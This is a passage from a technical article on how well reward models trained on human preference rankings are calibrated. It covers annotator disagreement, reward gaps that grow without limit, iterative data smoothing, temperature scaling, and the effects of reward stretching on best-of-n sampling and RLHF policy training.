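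In the paper's "rankings", workers saw only two responses at a time, so the paper doesn't test whether people who rank nine responses would make the same choices in new pairwise comparisons. Skvoretz and colleagues ran a similar test with occupations. Until someone repeats it with language-model responses, engineers who train on rankings should collect a few hundred new pairwise comparisons of their own.

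### Calibration and disagreement

The judgements also have to reflect the preferences of the target human population. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) defines calibration against those preferences and shows that a calibrated judge model can still bias the rewards. Suppose a judge gives one response a 70% chance of being preferred in two equally common kinds of pair, where humans would prefer it 90% and 50% of the time. The judge is right on average, but a reward model trained on its labels learns the same difference in reward for both kinds.

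In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models can identify pairs on which annotators disagree. In MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair, annotators disagreed about the better response in 39% of pairs, mostly because of taste or an unclear prompt. The team trained one Bradley–Terry model on the majority label for each pair and another on every annotator's label. The table shows the average probability that each model assigned to the response it scored higher in each test pair.

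| Test pairs | Trained on majority labels | Trained on every label |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed | 0.786 | 0.669 |
| Annotators disagreed | 0.798 | 0.663 |
| Annotators disagreed strongly | 0.820 | 0.690 |
| Most annotators called a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 |

Both models were about as confident on disputed pairs as on agreed ones. Including every label lowered confidence on both groups but left it about equal between them. This is not a strict calibration test, because the team grouped pairs by the labels they received, and even when 80% of people would prefer the same option, a sample of four annotators will often include one dissenter. Still, a model that could predict disagreement should have been less confident on the disputed pairs. The groups are small, with 74 to 178 pairs each.

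A single reward per response can't match every split among annotators, so *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses several weighted reward functions. For every pair of responses, the weighted share of functions that favour one response should equal the share of annotators who prefer it. In the 51/49 population described earlier, two functions would be enough, one for each group's ranking, weighted 0.51 and 0.49.

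Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of functions needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the allowed average squared error. In their experiments, small groups of reward models had a lower error than the best possible single reward. But they count a single reward as a vote of 0% or 100% on every pair, ignoring the size of the gap between the two responses' rewards, so the comparison doesn't show that a group of reward models predicts annotators' choices better than one Bradley–Terry model.

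### Why reward gaps can grow without limit

With one ranking per prompt, an expressive model can keep lowering its training loss by widening the reward gaps between responses. If nothing else limits a gap, the predicted odds eventually grow roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so odds of 100 to 1 become about 1,000 to 1 after ten times as many steps. The gap then reflects how long training ran rather than how strongly annotators preferred the response.

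*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) illustrates the problem with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first option with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. The first option wins that single comparison with probability 0.73, and the third wins with probability 0.27. Minimizing the loss then pushes the winner's reward infinitely far above the loser's, even when the winner is the third option.

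Opposite choices on similar prompts limit the gaps between the rewards a neural model learns, but this effect weakens as the model memorises individual responses. Stopping training early keeps the gaps finite but doesn't make them accurate. Zhu and colleagues show that after one training step from equal rewards, the gap between two options is proportional to the difference in their net wins (wins minus losses). One step on the ranking A, B, C therefore spaces the three rewards evenly whatever their true values, and the learning rate sets the spacing.

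Iterative data smoothing changes the labels during training:

1. Train the model for one pass through the data, starting with a label of 1 for the winner of each pair.
2. Replace each label with a weighted average of its old value and the model's current prediction.
3. Repeat with the new labels.

In the language-model experiments, the model's prediction had a weight of 0.7 in the new label. If the model predicts 0.6 after the first pass, the label falls from 1 to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. The loss for that pair is then lowest at a reward gap of 0.94 instead of at infinity.

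The theory relies on frequent comparisons moving the rewards before their labels change much, while the label for a rare comparison drifts towards 0.5 and loses its influence. Preference datasets have few repeated comparisons, so this distinction applies only loosely to them. The method also needs suitable settings and a stopping point, because in the simplified equations that Zhu and colleagues analyse, training settles only when every option has the same reward.

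The team tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. A 6-billion-parameter reward model supplied new labels, drawn at random from its Bradley–Terry probabilities. With ordinary training, the test loss began to rise after one or two passes through the data, but with smoothing it kept falling until it levelled off. When scored by the 6-billion-parameter model, language models trained on the ordinary rewards soon got worse, while those trained on the smoothed rewards kept improving. Log loss depends on both calibration and how well a model tells responses apart, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from calibration.

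### Calibration of trained reward models

Recent measurements of calibration range from good to very poor. *RewardUQ* reports an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.1 for models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench. The smaller models mostly predicted probabilities near 0.5 and were slightly overconfident when their predictions were further from 0.5. The paper attributes the diminishing returns from larger models to greater overconfidence. Its tuning process excluded settings with an ECE above 0.05 on validation data, so models tuned only for accuracy may be less well calibrated.

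*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 26.7% for a baseline with 32 billion parameters. Two models that predict a probability for each quality level, instead of a single reward, had ECEs of 10.6% and 5.2%. Their accuracy was also higher, at 81% and 91% compared with 70% for the baseline. The test grouped responses as bad, normal or good, which makes these figures hard to compare with figures for pairs of responses.

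Thies and colleagues measured the calibration of Bradley–Terry models on RewardBench 2, where each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones. They used the Plackett–Luce formula to turn the four rewards into each response's probability of being the best. (The formula in their appendix uses the raw rewards, but Plackett–Luce requires their exponentials.) Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. This correlation was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions.

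These benchmarks have fixed answers, so they measure whether a model's confidence matches how often it picks the response the benchmark counts as better, not whether it predicts how many annotators would prefer that response. A model that assigns 99% probability to every correct answer would score very well on RewardBench 2, even if a third of annotators preferred another response.

Thies and colleagues also come close to testing rank breaking directly, using two small datasets of people's rankings, 602 of films and 170 of German political parties. They split the rankings into pairs, trained a separate classifier for each pair of items, and adjusted its probabilities to match observed frequencies. The classifiers were well calibrated, but calibration became poor when the team fitted one strength per item to the classifiers' predictions. The team attributes this to rank breaking. However,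 a Plackett–Luce model trained on whole rankings was also poorly calibrated on both datasets, so the poor calibration may come more from the restriction to one strength per item than from splitting the rankings into pairs.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) estimates how uncertain each reward is by predicting an interval for it, and uses held-out data to set the interval's width. For 90% coverage with 999 held-out examples, the method uses the width that covers 900 of them. New rewards should fall inside the interval at least 90% of the time if the new responses resemble the held-out ones. Reinforcement learning makes that resemblance less likely because it changes what the language model writes.

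### Learning the strength of a preference

*Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) criticises the Bradley–Terry loss for treating all pairs the same, regardless of the difference in quality, and proposes margins that adapt to each pair. Margins can help a model separate good responses from bad ones, but they change its probabilities. For example, if annotators prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and the loss requires every winner to lead by a fixed margin of 1, the learned reward gap is 1.20, compared with 0.69 without the margin.

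*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) instead infers the relative strength of preferences from extra evidence, such as how quickly an annotator chose. People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, but some annotators are faster than others, so ResponseRank compares response times only within a group, such as one annotator's choices. It ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and applies the Plackett–Luce loss to their reward gaps. To keep the gaps positive, it adds an item with a fixed score of 0 at the end of the ranking.

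For two comparisons with reward gaps g_1 for the faster and g_2 for the slower, the model maximises

[e^(g_1) / (e^(g_1) + e^(g_2) + 1)] × [e^(g_2) / (e^(g_2) + 1)]

With one comparison, this reduces to e^g/(e^g + 1), the Bradley–Terry probability. With more comparisons, the gaps also have to fit the order of the response times, so they no longer have to match the odds of each choice. Engineers who need preference probabilities from this method should check the scale of its rewards on held-out judgements.

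Kaufmann and colleagues evaluate strength with the Pearson distance correlation, the correlation between the sizes of the true and learned gaps. Doubling all the rewards leaves it at 1, although the probabilities become overconfident. For the three pairs in the running example, the uneven stretching from best-against-worst selection lowers it to 0.96. Researchers can compute it exactly only in simulations, where the true rewards are known.

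In simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% of the data to match ordinary Bradley–Terry training. Shuffling the response times removed the advantage, which suggests that it came from the times, not the change of loss. The team also reports gains on language data, where agreement between annotators indicated preference strength, and on control tasks with simulated signals. None of these tests used annotators' actual response times.

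### Effects on best-of-n and policy training

As Sun and colleagues point out, picking the best of n responses depends only on how the rewards order them, so doubling the reward gaps on one prompt and halving them on another doesn't change which response is picked. Poor calibration matters for this use only when whatever causes it also changes the order, for instance by rewarding length.

Reinforcement learning, which does depend on the sizes of the gaps, usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting model. If π_0(y) is the starting probability of response y, the best possible policy gives it a probability proportional to

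π_0(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

Only r/β matters here, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The table starts from equal probabilities for A, B and C.

| Rewards | β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| Doubled | 1 | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| Doubled | 2 | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| From best-against-worst pairs | 1 | 70% | 21% | 9% |

Engineers who tune β by experiment compensate for a uniform stretch in the rewards without having to measure it. But no value of β corrects the best-against-worst rewards in the last row. Under the true rewards, the odds of A to B equal the odds of B to C at every β, while under the best-against-worst rewards the odds of A to B are always higher.

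Stretching rewards by different amounts on different prompts has the same effect as using a different β for each prompt. The language model moves further from its starting point on prompts where the reward gaps are exaggerated, whether or not annotators cared more about those prompts. Some algorithms, such as the original version of GRPO, reduce this problem. GRPO divides each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation across the sampled responses, which cancels any stretch that is uniform within a prompt. But this also removes real differences in the size of the gaps between prompts, so a trivial difference in quality on one prompt can count as much as a serious one on another.

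### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects overconfident probabilities by dividing every reward gap by a single number, the temperature T. Engineers choose T to minimise log loss on held-out judgements and leave the reward model unchanged. Accuracy stays the same because dividing by T doesn't change which response scores higher. If training doubled all the gaps, T = 2 restores the true probabilities.

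For the rewards learned from best-against-worst pairs, the best temperature is about 1.5. It corrects most of the error but leaves some behind.

| Pair | True probability | Before scaling | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 67% | 77% | 69% |
| A beats C | 80% | 89% | 80% |
| B beats C | 67% | 71% | 64% |

Temperature scaling works less well when the stretch varies between prompts. Suppose annotators prefer the better response by 2 to 1 on two equally common kinds of prompt, but the model has doubled the reward gap on one kind and halved it on the other. The best single temperature, about 1.7, lowers the first prediction from 80% to 70%, close to the correct 67%, but also lowers the second from 59% to 55%, further from 67%. Different tie rates can cause this variation. A separate temperature for each kind of prompt would fix this example if engineers knew which prompts belonged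 together and had enough fresh judgements for each kind.

### Measured and derived distortions

Experiments have confirmed some of these distortions in trained reward models, but the evidence for others comes only from theory or from studies of people's choices.

| Distortion | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Overconfidence from repeated passes through the data | Measured: test loss rises after one or two passes (Zhu and colleagues) |
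| Equal confidence on agreed and disputed pairs | Measured in models trained on direct comparisons (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Exaggerated gaps when training includes only clear winners | Measured with simulated annotators, and in the rewards implied by DPO |
| Uneven stretching from best-against-worst pairs | Derived from Plackett–Luce |
| Shrinkage from random display order | Derived; experiments have measured position bias in choices, not its effect on rewards |
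| Narrow error bars from overlapping pairs | Derived; simulations support the variance formulas |

The effect of best-against-worst selection would be fairly easy to measure. Engineers could train the same reward model twice from one set of complete rankings, once on all the pairs and once on only the best and worst response to each prompt, keeping the number of updates and the total weight of each prompt the same. They could then collect annotators' comparisons on new prompts, including many between responses of similar quality, and measure how far each model's probabilities were from the annotators' choices and whether a single temperature could correct them.
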